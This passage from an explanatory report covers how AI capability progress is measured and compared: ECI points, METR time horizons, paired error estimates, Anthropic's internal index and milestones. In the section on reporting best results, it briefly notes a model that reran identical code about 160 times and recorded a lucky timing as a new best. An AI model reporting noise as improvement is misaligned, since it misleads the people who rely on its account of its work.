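Benchmarks also measure precisely only within a limited range of ability. In a deliberately simple calculation, *A Benchmark Is a Sensor* estimates that a score of 50% on the private version of FrontierMath's hardest tier determines a model's position on the ECI to within 0.75 points, while a score of 95% determines it only to within 4 points.

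It is encouraging that AI models don't get tired and that researchers can reset them and repeat an experiment thousands of times, which psychologists can't do with people. But the ECI and the time horizon differ in the basic shape of their trends, while early thermometers disagreed only slightly. AI also has no fixed point like the freezing point of water, which is the same whatever thermometer we use, and people design new benchmarks around the models they want to tell apart.

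### What order alone can support

Many useful claims need only order, so they hold whatever the true shape of the scale. This table uses the ECI values of GPT-4 (126), GPT-4.5 (138) and GPT-5 (150):

| Claim | Is order enough? |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4 | yes |
| GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 by more than GPT-4.5 did | yes, because GPT-4.5 is between them |
| One company reached another's level eight months later | yes, because the unit is months |
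| The step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 was bigger than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | no |
| Capability grew faster after 2024 | no |
| GPT-5 is 57% of the way to AGI | no, and it also needs agreed start and end points |
| GPT-5 is twice as capable as GPT-4 | no, and it also needs a true zero |

Even the claims that pass require the tests to agree on the order. Tests mostly agree on how AI models rank, but not when the scale also includes people. In *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, how people rank relative to the models depends on the skill.

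Some claims avoid the problem because they are about a quantity with its own unit. For example, METR's horizon is measured in minutes, and its doubling time can get shorter whether or not minutes measure capability. Similarly, a company can spend twice as much on AI without getting twice the benefit.

People can also make rough judgments about large gaps without a proper scale. Most would agree that the United States is closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is, although nobody can measure democracy in units. Similarly, nearly any sensible curve would make the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 larger than the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The 2024 speed-up is a harder case, because the ECI estimate of its size could be as low as 1.3 times, and a modest change in the curve could account for much of that.

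## Comparing the gains of different systems

*Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 scored 10.3% on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0 and its successor scored 70.6%. We could describe this as a gain of 60 percentage points, a two-thirds reduction in errors, or a 21-fold increase in the odds of success. Each description uses a different differential measure, which is a rule for calculating how much better one system is than another from their results.

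Equal steps on a scale may not be equal gains in ability, and none of these measures solves that problem. They are still useful for different practical questions, and fail in different cases.

### Three ways to compare two scores

Let p_A be the older system's score and p_B the newer one's, both as fractions:

score difference = p_B − p_A

share of remaining errors removed = (p_B − p_A) / (1 − p_A)

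odds ratio = [p_B / (1 − p_B)] / [p_A / (1 − p_A)]

| Change in score | Difference | Errors removed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 1 point | 1% | 2.0 |
| 50% to 51% | 1 point | 2% | 1.04 |
| 98% to 99% | 1 point | 50% | 2.0 |
| CyberGym, 67% to 83% | 16 points | 48% | 2.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, 10.3% to 70.6% | 60 points | 67% | 21 |

CyberGym tests whether an AI agent can find known security flaws in real software from a short description. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 83%, according to the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's April 2026 report on the model's abilities and risks.

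The score difference helps estimate how much more work of the same kind a system can do. On CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, a gain of 16 points is about 240 more successes. The measure fails near the ends of the scale, since the successor to a model at 83% can gain at most 17 points. By July, Anthropic had dropped CyberGym because it considered the benchmark saturated.

The gap between two systems also depends on what counts as success. In a test where models must turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, Claude Mythos 5 fully succeeded in 88.4% of runs and Claude Opus 5 in 52.4%, a gap of 36 points. If partial progress also counts, the scores are 90.0% and 87.2%, a gap of 2.8 points.

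The share of errors removed is more useful to someone who has to find and fix the mistakes. A model that improves from 98% to 99% makes half as many mistakes. At low scores the measure barely changes, because going from 1% to 2% doubles the successes but removes only about 1% of the errors. At high scores, wrong answers in the benchmark's answer key distort it. Suppose 2% of the key is wrong, so that a perfect model would score 98%. A model that rises from 96% to 98% has removed all of its real errors, but the measured share is only half.

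The odds ratio treats raising the success rate from 1% to 2% the same as cutting the error rate from 2% to 1%. It also fits the logistic curves behind the ECI and METR's time horizon. But it's easy to misread. Claude Sonnet 5.5's odds of success are 21 times its predecessor's, yet it succeeds only about 7 times as often. The ratio also stops being useful at a perfect score. Claude Mythos Preview solved every challenge Anthropic gave it from Cybench, another security benchmark, in all ten trials, so its odds ratio against any weaker model is infinite.

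These measures can rank two improvements differently. Going from 10% to 30% is a gain of 20 points and removes 22% of the errors, while going from 90% to 97% is a gain of 7 points and removes 70%.

### ECI differences

Subtracting one ECI value from another makes it possible to compare systems that have no benchmark in common. In November 2026, Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 and GPT-6 Astra 169. The gap is 5 points, and Epoch's line for reasoning models rises by about 14 points a year, so the gap is worth

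5 / 14 × 12 ≈ 4.3 months

of progress at the frontier.

How much difference 5 points makes to a test score depends on the benchmark. The gap multiplies the odds of success by e^(slope × 5). Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives WeirdML a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21:

| | Slope 0.08 | Slope 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of success multiplied by | e^0.4 ≈ 1.5 | e^1.05 ≈ 2.9 |
| Better model's expected score if the other scores 50% | 60% | 74% |
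| Better model's expected score if the other scores 90% | 93% | 96% |

A 5-point lead could be obvious on one benchmark and indistinguishable from noise on another, especially if both models score near the maximum.

Ho and colleagues suggest making ECI points more intuitive by counting in "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps". One jump is about 24 ECI points, so Claude Fable 5.2's lead is about a fifth of a jump. They concede that people's impressions of models are vague, and that it is hard to say what a system two jumps beyond today's best could do.

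A small ECI difference can also hide a large gain in one area. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a model that Anthropic uses only internally. It was only 1.5 points ahead on the company's version of the index, or about a month of progress, but did much better on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic didn't give the model the usual range of general skills because it had a narrower purpose.

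### Ratios of time horizons

For time horizons, the natural comparison is a ratio, which we can convert into doublings:

doublings = log₂(newer horizon / older horizon)

METR puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.6 at 719 minutes, although the second figure is very uncertain. The ratio is 719 / 293 ≈ 2.45, or 1.3 doublings. Both values have to come from the same version of METR's analysis. METR's January figure for Claude Opus 4.5, 320 minutes, would lower the ratio to 2.2.

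To turn doublings into calendar time, we have to pick a doubling time. If we use 131 days, METR's January figure for models released since 2023, this gain equals 170 days of progress. If we use 89 days, the figure for models released since 2024, it equals 115 days. The two models came out less than three months apart, so progress between them was faster than either trend.

A horizon ratio also implies an odds ratio if both models' success rates fall at the same speed as tasks get longer. An increase of 1.3 doublings then multiplies the odds of success by e^(1.3β) at every task length. GPT-5's published horizons imply a β of 0.56, which gives a factor of about 2.1, enough to raise a 50% success rate to 67%.

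If the two curves have different slopes, no single ratio describes the gain. Suppose β were 0.56 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.45 for Claude Opus 4.6. The 50% horizon would still have grown 2.45 times, but the 80% horizon would have grown only 1.6 times, from about 52 minutes to 85. The 2.45 ratio would then overstate the improvement for a company that needs reliable work.

### Months ahead of trend

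To judge whether a model is unusually good for its time, we can compare it with the trend on its release date:

months ahead = 12 × (model's score − trend's value on that date) / trend's rise per year

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* compared the gains of different systems using an index built only from cybersecurity tests. On that index, Claude Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead.

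Claude Mythos Preview has a smaller lead on Anthropic's general index. A comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes company figures showing that the trend through Claude Opus 4.6 rose by about 13.6 points a year and that Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. This is a lead of 5.1 months. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released later, was 1.0 point above the same trend, or less than a month ahead.

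The result depends on the trend line as much as on the model. If the trend rose by 20 points a year, the same 5.8-point lead would equal only 3.5 months of progress. Release dates also affect the result. If a company waits three months to release a finished model, the model looks three months less advanced.

### Compute-equivalent gain

A compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which developers would have to increase training compute to match an improvement using the old methods. It is especially useful for improvements that require no extra training, such as a better scaffold.

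Ho and colleagues' formula, C = k ln F + b, gives a simple way to calculate it. If methods stay the same, raising capability by ΔC takes

e^(ΔC / k)

times as much compute. On their original scale, *k* is 0.168 and 5 ECI points are about 0.21 units, so the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 is equivalent to e^1.25, or about 3.5 times the training compute. This doesn't mean that Anthropic used 3.5 times as much.

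The answer is very sensitive to *k*, which Ho and colleagues could estimate only roughly. Halving *k* would square the factor, to about 12.

Some improvements have no compute equivalent. A scaffold that saves notes can let a model recall a phone number the next day. A model with no way of carrying information between sessions couldn't recall the number even if it were trained on 1,000 times as much compute.

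### Efficiency relative to people

Some comparisons measure how much of a resource a system uses to get a result, relative to people:

relative efficiency = resource people use / resource AI uses for the same result

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) applied this idea to AI research. In eight open-ended tasks, a model designed experiments and drew conclusions from them. The same coding agent ran the experiments every time, which limited the effect of programming skill on the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task among 24 experts. The efficiency of AI models on this test has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so a model on that trend would have been roughly level with the best human attempts in the summer of 2026.

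Dividing one model's relative efficiency by another's gives the gain between them, and the human baseline cancels out. But each model's relative efficiency depends heavily on the baseline. When the baseline is the best of many expert attempts, a model with a relative efficiency below 1 could still be better than most of the experts. Relative efficiency also covers only one resource. Using 2.3 times less compute for experiments doesn't make research 2.3 times as fast, because researchers also spend time on other things and the model itself costs money to run.

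Anthropic makes a related comparison by converting some scores into hours of human effort. For a task in which a model has to make a program run faster, the Claude Opus 5 system card equates a 4-fold speed-up with 1 hour of human work, a 200-fold speed-up with 8 hours and a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours. Going from 200 to 300 therefore represents 32 extra hours of work, compared with 7 for going from 4 to 200. The conversion stops at 40 hours, and Claude Opus 4.7 had already reached a 372-fold speed-up, so it can't be used to compare the later scores of 431 for Claude Mythos 5 and 449 for Claude Opus 5 in hours of work.

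### Conditions for a fair comparison

Both systems should get the same test items, scaffold, tools, number of attempts and token budget. Tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The testers should also try equally hard to get the best performance out of each system.

Changing the items in a test can help one model and hurt another. When Anthropic removed the two easiest bugs to exploit from an earlier version of the Firefox test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better. Anthropic suspects that the model had been spotting these promising bugs but failing to exploit them, and that it explored the others more thoroughly once they were gone.

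Testers should also state which version of a model they used. Results were published for two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, an early one and a much stronger one from April. Epoch AI gives this as one reason people disagreed about whether the model was better than GPT-5.5.

Token budgets are hard to equalize across models. Claude Opus 5.5 produced 260 million tokens at its maximum effort setting on the test battery in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, compared with a median of 88 million for similar models. Giving every model the same number of tokens would not equalize the cost. *How good is Mythos?* estimates that GPT-5.5 is 4 to 5 times cheaper per token than Claude Mythos Preview. Any fixed limit can also favor one model, because some models keep improving with more tokens after others have stopped. Plotting each model's score against its cost is therefore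 more informative than reporting a single score.

Unequal numbers of attempts do little harm to a comparison if the score is an average. On Cybench, Claude Mythos Preview had 10 trials per challenge and the other models had 30, which only makes its average slightly noisier. If a challenge counted as solved after one success, the difference would matter a great deal, because a model with a 10% chance of success per trial would have a 65% chance of solving the challenge in 10 trials and a 96% chance in 30.

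Reporting the best result has the same problem. In one case from the system card, a user asked Claude Mythos Preview to speed up some code. The model ran about 160 further experiments, many of them on identical code, and recorded a time of 7.473 microseconds as a new best. The typical time was still about 7.58 microseconds, so the apparent gain of 1.4% was due to luck.

Small differences in how models are prompted can also change the gap between their scores. ExploitBench measures how many of 16 stages a model completes in attacking Chrome's JavaScript engine. Claude Opus 5 averaged 9.62 stages on its own and 10.14 when the testing software told it to keep trying. Claude Mythos 5 averaged 10.80 with the same encouragement. The fair comparison, with both models encouraged, gives a gap of 0.66 stages. If only Claude Mythos 5 were encouraged, the gap would be 1.18.

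Published comparisons often break these rules because copying a competitor's score takes less work than testing its model. Digital Applied (2026) notes that the Claude Fable 5 system card takes other companies' coding scores from those companies' own reports. The ECI has some of the same problem because the benchmark results Epoch collects from outside sources generally weren't produced with the same scaffold for every model.

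### Testing the model or the whole system

Holding the scaffold constant isolates the model's contribution, but people use the whole system. Burnell and colleagues argue for testing that system, including its instructions, its built-in tools and any other AI systems it can call. Companies often don't disclose how the parts work, and it may not be possible to separate them. Even if the parts could be separated, testing the model alone would not show how the product performs. They add that the human brain also consists of many interconnected systems.

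They acknowledge the drawback that a model seems to become more intelligent when someone builds better software around it. They compare this to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

A system can also score lower than its underlying model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the two products share a model, but Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that pass some requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. This happens in less than 5% of ordinary sessions, but it happened in 20.9% of Terminal-Bench trials, according to Digital Applied. If Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 20 percentage points less often than Claude Mythos 5 on those trials, Claude Fable 5 would score about 4 points lower than Claude Mythos 5 on the benchmark.

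Burnell and colleagues are right about decisions to buy or deploy a system. To find out why a new system is better, researchers need to change one part at a time. The scores in this example are made up:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 50% |
| New model | 55% | 75% |

The new system scores 75%, which is 35 points higher than the old system's 40%. Switching to the new model adds 15 points with the old scaffold and 25 with the new one, so there is no single correct way to divide the gain between the model and the scaffold. But publishing only the two systems' scores would encourage readers to credit the model with all 35 points.

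### Testing both systems on the same questions

Using the same questions for both systems also makes the estimate of the gap more precise. If a test happens to include many easy questions, both scores go up, and much of that luck cancels when we subtract one from the other. The formula for the variance of a difference shows this:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the systems tend to succeed on the same questions. A larger covariance reduces the uncertainty of the gap.

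Suppose model A answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and model B answers 70:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 68 | 12 |
| A wrong | 2 | 18 |

For a single question, Var(A) is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and Var(B) is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The covariance is the share of questions that both get right minus the share we would expect if their successes were unrelated, which is 0.68 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.12. The variance of the difference is therefore 0.16 + 0.21 − 2 × 0.12 = 0.13.

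The standard error is the square root of that variance divided by the number of questions, √(0.13 / 100), or 3.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for A's 10-point lead runs from about 3 to 17 points, so A is probably better. If we ignored the pairing, the standard error would be √(0.37 / 100), or 6.1 points, and the interval would run from −2 to 22, so we couldn't rule out that the models were equally good. To get the same precision with a separate set of questions for each model, we would need about 285 questions in each set.

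Pairing matters most for small gaps on tests of moderate size. Large gaps can be clear without it, as with Claude Mythos Preview's 16-point lead on CyberGym, which is about 10 times its unpaired standard error. Pairing also can't make up for too few tasks. Claude Mythos Preview completed one simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, so either model could be much better.

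Readers can't calculate a paired error from two overall percentages, because they don't know which questions each system got right. Developers could fix this by publishing the results for every question or, if the questions have to stay private, at least a table like the one above.

### Anthropic's internal index

Since April 2026, Anthropic has used its own version of the ECI, the Anthropic ECI or AECI, to watch for signs that its progress is speeding up. Anthropic fits the same kind of curve as Epoch to about 300 models, most of them from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It treats each way of running a model, such as with or without written reasoning, as a separate model and uses the best one for the trend.

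To measure acceleration, Anthropic keeps only the models that set a new company record, splits them at a chosen model, and fits one line to each part of the trend:

slope ratio = slope after the split / slope before the split

A ratio of 2 means scores rose twice as fast after the split. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried three splits and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. The range is wide because the line fitted after the split covers few models and little time. If the split is at Claude Opus 4.6, released about two months earlier, a 2-point error in the gap between the two models' scores changes the later slope by 12 points a year.

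Anthropic also checked whether removing groups of benchmarks changed the result. It then refitted the index as it would have looked on earlier release dates, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first comes out. The company considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty, since another reasonable selection could make Claude Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

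The ratio can't show what caused a speed-up. Anthropic's safety policy covers AI doubling the pace of AI progress, and the company concluded that this hadn't happened. It interviewed the people behind the main advances, who said AI had given them little help, but it admits it can't substantiate this publicly. Staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about 4 times as productive. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of overall progress this way would take roughly 10 times that uplift, because research also needs computing power. Cotra later gave a much lower estimate, that a tenfold speed-up of researchers would be enough.

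In later system cards, Anthropic found no further acceleration. In July, it gave Claude Opus 5 an AECI of 162.1 (95% interval 158.0 to 167.3) and Claude Mythos 5 an AECI of 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4), and called them statistically indistinguishable. In September, it gave Claude Mythos 5.1 an AECI of 161.98 and placed it roughly on the trend since Claude Mythos Preview. METR used the same index for its 1.9-fold estimate but compared different periods.

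These intervals probably understate the uncertainty. Anthropic calculates them by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. Any two selections share most of their benchmarks, so the results vary less than they would with new sets of benchmarks. For a simple average, the interval is about half as wide as it should be if we treat the benchmarks as a random sample of all suitable ones. The refits would be more useful for comparing models. Anthropic could subtract Claude Mythos 5's score from Claude Opus 5's within each refit and publish the spread of the differences, which would give a paired estimate of the gap.

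Anthropic warns against comparing its AECI values directly with Epoch's, although both scales set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and give similar scores to the underlying model of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (162.5 from Epoch and 161.3 from Anthropic). Most of Anthropic's benchmarks are private, and only a few models and tests link its internal results to the public ones, so a point on one scale may represent a larger or smaller gain than a point on the other. Anthropic also refits the whole index whenever it adds models, which shifts the old values slightly, so the safest AECI comparisons are between models in the same system card.

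## What makes a checkpoint adequate

A comparison of two models can use results from a single system card. A trend needs results from models that came out months or years apart, and testers often change their tasks and methods in between. The formula for the doubling time between two METR checkpoints shows where errors can get in:

doubling time = days between releases / log₂(newer horizon / older horizon)

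The answer depends on the dates, the two horizons and the choice of models. A trend can therefore rest on a checkpoint only under certain conditions:

- Testers can identify the system and run it again. Otherwise they can't check a surprising result or repeat the test when the tasks change.
- The result is inside the range that the test can measure. Outside it, the number depends more on the shape of the fitted curve than on what the model did.
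- The result has a stated error range. A doubling means little if either horizon could be wrong by a factor of three.
- The method matches the one used for earlier points, including the conditions for a fair comparison. Otherwise a change in the test can look like a change in AI.
- The system was at the frontier, under a rule that the analyst chose before seeing the results. Otherwise the analyst can make the line steeper or flatter by picking models.
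- The result has a known link to the target of the forecast. A trend in programming tasks supports a forecast about AGI only if we know how the two are related.

A checkpoint that fails one of these conditions can still be useful, but for fewer purposes.

### Results near the edge of a test's range

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the model usually passes and some longer ones that it usually fails. The version 1.1 suite soon ran short of tasks that models usually fail. It has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them, and no task takes more than 30 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the suite nearly saturated.

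On 8 May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, it warned about measurements above 16 hours. Epoch requires at least four mid-range scores per model, which protects the ECI from a similar problem.

Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, was below the 16-hour limit but close enough for small decisions to matter. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tried several reasonable ways of analyzing its results:

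| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Published method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 hours |
| Correct for random errors in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Use only private tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Use only private tasks and correct the human times | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Leaving out the public tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, but changed most models' horizons by only 5–10%. The most likely explanation is that a few tasks can change the estimate a lot when a model is near the limit of what the suite can measure. Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five public tasks in AI research. Claude Opus 4.5 had never succeeded at one of them, and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Such a large drop could also mean that the model had seen the public tasks in training, but Anthropic told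 METR that it hadn't trained the model on them, and simple checks found no sign of memorization. Claude Opus 4.6 also did well on similar optimization tasks elsewhere.

### What an error range covers

Claude Opus 4.6's 95% range runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top is about 12 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings, which is nearly 16 months of progress at METR's doubling time of 131 days.

METR calculates the range by repeatedly drawing task families, tasks and attempts at random from the model's results and fitting a new curve each time. The range therefore shows how much the horizon might change with a different selection of similar tasks. It doesn't include errors in the human times or uncertainty about the shape of the curve. METR considers the selection of tasks the larger problem, and most of its alternative analyses gave horizons inside the published range. But for Claude Opus 4.6, the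 lowest figure in the table above is almost exactly at the bottom of the range. All the alternatives are below the published estimate, so the true horizon is probably less than 12 hours.

The top of the range is even less reliable, because 66 hours is more than twice the length of the longest task. An earlier upper limit, for Claude Opus 4.5, was about 21 hours on the original suite. METR said at the time that it would be surprised if the true horizon were over 20 hours, but that the suite had too few long tasks to rule this out. After METR added more, the upper limit fell to about 12 hours.

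A wide range for a model's horizon matters less when the trend is longer. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 came out about 35 months later. If we ignore the error in GPT-4's horizon, the doubling time between them is 4.7 months, and it stays between 3.5 and 5.5 months across the range for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.5 came out less than three months before Claude Opus 4.6, so the same range makes the pace between those two almost impossible to judge.

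### Lower bounds and estimates

An estimate of 16 hours means the horizon is probably near 16 hours, but a lower bound of 16 hours means only that the horizon is probably no shorter than that, so it could be 20 hours or 200.

The lower bound on a model's time horizon is the low end of its estimated range, even when the estimate is above 16 hours, where METR's warning applies. If a model had an estimate of 20 hours and a range that started at 8, the data would support a lower bound of about 8 hours, not 16. Claude Opus 4.6 has an estimate of 12 hours and a lower bound of 5.3 hours.

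Recording a lower bound as an estimate makes progress look slower. Suppose the best model's horizon doubles every four months, from 2 hours to 64, but the test can't measure horizons above 16 hours. If researchers record the last two models as 16 hours instead of 32 and 64, a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the six horizons gives a doubling time of 6.4 months, and progress appears to stop after the fourth model.

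Leaving out the last two models would fix this example, but real measurements are noisy. Researchers would drop models that happened to test well and keep similar ones that tested badly, which would again make growth look too slow.

A better method is to fit the line so that estimates and bounds count differently. Let *m* be the trend's prediction for the model's release date, and σ the typical error, both in doublings. An estimate *y* and a lower bound *L* contribute these amounts to the likelihood, which measures how well the line fits:

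estimate: φ((y − m) / σ) / σ

lower bound: 1 − Φ((L − m) / σ)

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the share of the curve to the left of a given point. With a typical error of one doubling, the two formulas give:

| Horizon the trend predicts | Fit with an estimate of 16 hours | Fit with "at least 16 hours" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 8 hours | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 16 hours | 0.40 | 0.50 |
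| 32 hours | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| 64 hours | 0.05 | 0.98 |

The numbers are comparable only within a column. The estimate counts against predictions that are too high or too low. The bound counts against low predictions but barely distinguishes a prediction of 32 hours from one of 64. It can therefore be good evidence that progress hasn't stalled, but it can't show how fast progress has been.

### Withdrawn models and revised estimates

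When METR introduced version 1.1, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It left out some of the others because companies had withdrawn them. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the scaffold, and some models had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. METR tested o1-preview and one version of GPT-4 on the new tasks before OpenAI withdrew them, but had to use its old testing software.

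To cover the whole period since 2019, METR combined the new estimates with the old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The doubling time was 196 days, the same as before. This match is less reassuring because both versions used the same estimates for the three oldest models, and nobody knows how those models would have done on the new tasks.

METR can correct some errors without running a model again. Until March 2026, its fitting procedure included a penalty on steep curves, which made all the curves slightly too shallow. A shallower curve tends to make a strong model's 50% horizon too long and a weak model's too short, so the penalty exaggerated the growth in horizons. Removing it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR could recalculate the horizons of withdrawn models too, because it still had their results.

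A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. That matters little over three years but a great deal over three months. A forecast that uses the earlier values needs all of them replaced, because correcting only the newest would create a false slowdown.

Changes to the testing software can also affect results. METR ran five models on the original tasks with both its old and new software. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Some of this is random variation between runs, but GPT-4o and o3 had significantly higher success rates with the old software. Without running the same models on the same tasks with both versions, METR couldn't have separated the effect of the software from the effect of the new tasks.

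Estimating a missing horizon from other benchmarks is a weak substitute for testing the model. In February 2026, one analyst tried this for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Adding data for one more model, Gemini 3.1, substantially changed the results.

Future tests may break the series altogether. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that most tasks that take people more than 16 hours aren't fully self-contained. It discusses replacements such as having AI judge task difficulty, which would avoid the cost of timing people. Many of the new measures wouldn't be in human hours, so researchers would need to run several models on both the old and new tests to connect them.

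### Models missing from the trend

METR publishes a horizon only once a model is public and it has an estimate it considers reliable, and it lacks the capacity to test every model. When it posted its warning about measurements above 16 hours, it had not published horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR tells readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models.

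Companies also have unreleased models. Leaving these out is reasonable if the trend is meant to describe what the public can use, but a forecast of what a company could do with its best system needs to include them. Either rule works if the analyst applies it consistently.

Switching between public and internal models can make progress look faster than it is. Suppose public models gain 14 ECI points a year and internal models are three months, or 3.5 points, ahead. An analyst who starts with a public model and ends a year later with an internal one will measure a gain of 17.5 points, which overstates the pace of progress by 25%.

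METR's assessment of Anthropic included unnamed internal models on a chart of the company's capability index. dprkay (*dprkay's Shortform*, November 2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw the chart with different selections of models, including only public models and only the Opus line. A one-time jump with the Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fitted the data quite well. This is a smaller acceleration than METR's estimate of 1.9 times.

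Two of the unnamed models have the same dates as public ones, and dprkay thinks they are different saved versions of the same models. If so, an analyst who treats each version as a separate step forward counts one model twice. Outsiders can't settle the question because they can't identify or run the internal models. METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even people with access might disagree about it.

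Some bias can remain even when the rule is chosen in advance. Many trends include only models that set a record, and a model is more likely to set one if its measured score happens to be too high. The newest point on such a trend is therefore more likely to be too high than too low. This bias is larger when measurements are less precise, as they are for the strongest models on METR's suite.

### Whether the result bears on the target

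METR's time horizon is much more closely linked to well-specified software work than to broader targets. The horizon was still growing in the November 2026 update, but Newsroom America reports that models designed AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR's doubling time would still be usable if the gap between the test and the target were constant, but Naam's data suggest that the gap between the test and real company work is growing. To check whether a gap is constant, a forecaster needs results on both the test and the target at several dates, because a single comparison shows only the gap's size at one date.

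### Milestones as an alternative

A milestone, such as writing a novel that qualified critics consider good, avoids some of these problems because it doesn't need a scale. It can also be far beyond anything that current tests measure. One proposal lists four properties of a good milestone:

- It is clearly defined and easy to evaluate.
- It marks an important step in AI's abilities or its effects on society.
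- It is the thing we care about, or something very close to it, instead of a stand-in.
- A fluke or a trick can't satisfy it.

Many famous milestones were stand-ins for broader abilities. Researchers once saw chess as a test of general reasoning, but search programs mastered it without being able to reason about anything else. GPT-4 could pass the bar exam, helped by the vast amount of legal text in its training data, but it lacked the reliable memory and extended reasoning that a lawyer needs. People who pass usually have those abilities, so the exam is a better test of them in people than in AI.

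Other milestones are easy to meet without the ability they are meant to indicate. In 1984, a publisher released *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a book of short prose and poetry by a program called Racter. It met the milestone of an AI publishing a book, but people were interested in it mainly because a computer had written it. Similarly, an AI could make its first accepted contribution to an open-source program by correcting a spelling mistake. Huang's version of AGI has the same weakness, because a company could briefly be worth $1 billion for reasons mostly unrelated to its founder's ability.

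Requiring success on a large random sample makes a fluke much less likely. For example, the milestone could be fixing half of the open problems in a sample of open-source projects, with the projects' maintainers deciding whether to accept each fix. But as AI improves, programmers will use it to fix the problems it can handle, leaving the ones it can't, so the success rate could stay flat while AI gets much better. Keeping a fixed set of old problems would prevent this, but the solutions could leak into training data, and the original maintainers might no longer be available to judge the fixes.

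A series of milestones can also give a false impression of the pace of progress. Suppose a robot matches human champions at skiing, tennis, gymnastics and swimming in quick succession. It might seem close to mastering every Olympic sport, even if it has made no progress on working with teammates. The number of sports it has mastered is weak evidence of how long the rest will take.

A milestone gives forecasters one date but no rate of progress, so it works best as a check on a trend. If researchers decide in advance what time horizon a project requires, success supports a lower bound on the model's horizon. A single failure is weaker evidence, since the model might have succeeded with a better scaffold or a larger budget.

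### Judging five checkpoints

The first four checkpoints below come from METR's version 1.1 suite, and the GPT-4 and GPT-5 horizons are the January 2026 values. The last checkpoint is GPT-5's score on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues.

| Condition | GPT-4: 3.5 minutes | GPT-5: 214 minutes | Claude Opus 4.6: 12 hours | Claude Mythos Preview (early) | GPT-5: 57% of AGI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
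| Identified and repeatable | identified, since withdrawn | yes, METR tested it again | identified public model | early version, since replaced | yes, but graders may differ |
| Inside the test's range | yes, but in the flat stretch | yes | near the edge | no | partly, with some domains at zero or full marks |
| Stated error range | 1.6–6.9 minutes | 117–480 minutes | 5.3–66 hours | no reliable upper limit | none |
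| Same method as earlier points | new tasks, old software | yes, after the March correction | yes | yes | yes, but only one earlier point |
| At the frontier | yes | yes | yes | yes, among public results | yes |
| Link to AGI | weak | weak | weak | weak | direct, under one definition |
| Best use | start of a long trend | long and recent trends | long trends, with its error range | lower bound | comparison with GPT-4 |

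## Extrapolating from checkpoints to AGI

With an adequate checkpoint and a growth rate, we can calculate when a measure will reach any value we choose. Treating the result as a date for AGI requires four premises:

1. The measure tracks the ability that AGI requires.
2. The measure will keep growing along the same trend.
3. A known value of the measure marks the goal.
4. A system that reaches that value is AGI.

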